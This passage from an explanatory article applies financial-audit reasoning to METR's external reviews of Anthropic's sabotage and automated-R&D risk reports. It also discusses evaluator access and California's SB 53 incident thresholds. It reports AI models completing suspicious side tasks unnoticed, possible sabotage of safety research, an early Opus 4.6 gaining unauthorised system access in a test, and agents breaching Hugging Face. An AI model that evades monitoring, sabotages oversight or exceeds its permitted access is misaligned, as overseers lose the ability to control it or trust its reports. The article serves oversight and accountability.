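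According to METR's March review, five of the 16 had at first given more worrying answers. Three thought the replacement likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these employees to clarify their answers and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no and said it expected the company to correct this. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change an answer, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

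METR also found a gap in the argument, because AI that can't fully automate research might still speed it up dramatically, which could create some of the same risks. A developer would make the equivalent mistake in an incident-rate estimate by measuring one way of causing harm and drawing a conclusion about all of them.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based largely on its own tests of the model and the lack of credible public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any field of research after months of use. In ISA 540's terms, the developer's calculation failed, but the reviewer's own estimate and later events supported the result. An auditor should report these two findings separately. A developer whose conclusion is right for reasons missing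 from its file hasn't justified its margin, and its next conclusion may be wrong.

In its reviews, METR also found problems in answers that had looked complete. In 2025, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

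In the March 2026 review, METR learned privately that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments. Financial auditors reason the same way when they find an error in a sample. METR also objected that Anthropic had never said how much misaligned behavior would be compatible with its conclusion. Without such a limit, a reader can't tell whether a given number of bad events should count against the company.

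### When an absence of reports is evidence

Both spring reviews relied partly on the absence of warning signs. In March, METR wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. Such an absence is evidence of low risk only to the extent that reports would have been likely if the risk had been high.

Let q be the reviewer's initial probability that the model has a dangerous ability. Let v be the chance that, if it does, a credible report would have appeared by now. Ignoring false reports, the probability after hearing nothing is

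q(1 − v) / [q(1 − v) + (1 − q)]

If the prior probability that a problem exists (q) is 10%, and the probability that someone would have published it if it existed (v) is 90%, the absence of reports reduces the probability that it exists to 1.1%. If v is 20%, that probability falls only to 8.2%. The reviewer should therefore justify v, which depends on whether people had the opportunity to find the problem, would have recognised it and would have published it in the time available.

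For the claim in the May review, v was probably high, because many people had access to Opus 4.6 and anyone who used it to automate a field of science would have had strong reasons to publicise it. The absence of reports was therefore reasonable supporting evidence, although a few months may have been too short for some fields and a company might have kept such a success secret. METR also had its own test results.

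The lack of dramatic public demonstrations suggests that the model's abilities are limited wherever people use it. The absence of public incidents is weaker evidence about sabotage, the subject of the March review. Several of the ways Anthropic thought sabotage could happen, such as tampering with safety research, would take place during internal work at the company, where outsiders couldn't see them.

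An early version of Opus 4.6 provides an example of the problem. In January 2026, it gained unauthorised access to a real system during a security test. Nobody had noticed when METR published its reviews in March and May, and Anthropic only discovered the incident in August. This doesn't contradict METR's statement, because the incident happened in a test rather than in public use.

For ordinary incidents, v can be close to zero. Hardly any news outlet would report that an agent had deleted one customer's files, so the absence of press reports barely supports the invented developer's clean record. Customer complaints are more informative if the damage is obvious. But if the developer counts the absence of complaints as separate evidence, it shouldn't also include complaints in its detection probability, because that would count the same evidence twice.

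### What reviewers could see and publish

An outside review is only as good as the reviewer's access, which has varied considerably.

| METR review | Main evidence from Anthropic | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | unredacted report, written answers, interviews | review for confidential information, no changes |
| March 2026, sabotage | unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | veto and redaction, one minor point reworded |
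| May 2026, automated research | risk report and private supplement | veto and redaction, neither used |
| October 2026, misalignment | internal risk report only | veto and redaction, neither used |
| November 2026, research acceleration | internal data, private report, interviews | redaction, used extensively |

When METR checked Anthropic's written answers in 2025, it was able to interview only one employee and couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. The October 2026 review was narrower still. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described it as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but didn't alter their conclusions.

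The November assessment had the opposite problem, because METR saw far more than it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing but can't check how METR weighed it.

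In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a legitimate reason to withhold research methods, but it would be a weaker reason to withhold incident counts and exposure, which reveal little about how to build a model.

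METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reviewer can accept a developer's overall conclusion and still reject its claim about a particular limit. In the invented developer's case, an auditor might agree that the agent is unlikely to cause serious damage but find that the 95% bound exceeds the limit.

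Separately from the November reviews, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving METR broader access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, citing TechCrunch, adds that METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

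METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow checks and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A reader should find out which tier an evaluator belonged to, because a developer with a veto can block an unfavourable review.

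### Who pays the reviewers

METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in commercial auditing, where the company under review pays the auditor. But METR can't do this kind of work without the companies' cooperation. It states on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free use of their models for its evaluations, research and engineering. A company that dislikes METR's findings could refuse to cooperate next time.

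The published reviews suggest that this dependence hasn't stopped METR from publishing criticism. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, when the company still had a veto. Anthropic had let METR disclose throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review was never published. But a few critical reviews can't rule out subtler effects, such as on which questions a reviewer pursues.

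Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. An AI model can catch arithmetic errors and gaps in an argument, but a model from the same family as the models being assessed isn't an independent auditor. The invented developer could use its own model to search the logs, as long as people or another company's model checked a sample of the results.

### Audit and reporting law

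California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, Business and Professions Code section 22757.10 onward) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk. As passed in 2025, it doesn't require an independent audit. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported shortly before the vote that legislators had removed third-party audits from the bill. The article argued that without them, exposing a developer that broke its safety commitments would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up.

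*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's law as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to verify their claims. It concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The contributors' later jobs also show how small the pool of experts is. Since working on the report, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports.

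The law's reporting threshold is high. Under section 22757.11, a "critical safety incident" covers four cases:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

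A catastrophic risk, in turn, involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much this threshold leaves out. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the breach did not meet it. Without deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, the breach would have been reportable under the statute only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth case describes.

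OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation of an incident or routine sharing of its lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that they require independent investigations of the most serious cases, specify which data developers must preserve, and try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

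These changes would give auditors more incidents to examine and better records of them. But none of GovAI's seven main recommendations mentions exposure, so a developer borrowing a rate from the resulting reports would still need to find out how many runs they cover. Until the thresholds change, an auditor should give no weight to a developer's statement that it has never had a reportable incident in California, because the statement could be true even if the invented developer's agent deleted files in every one of its 20,000 runs.
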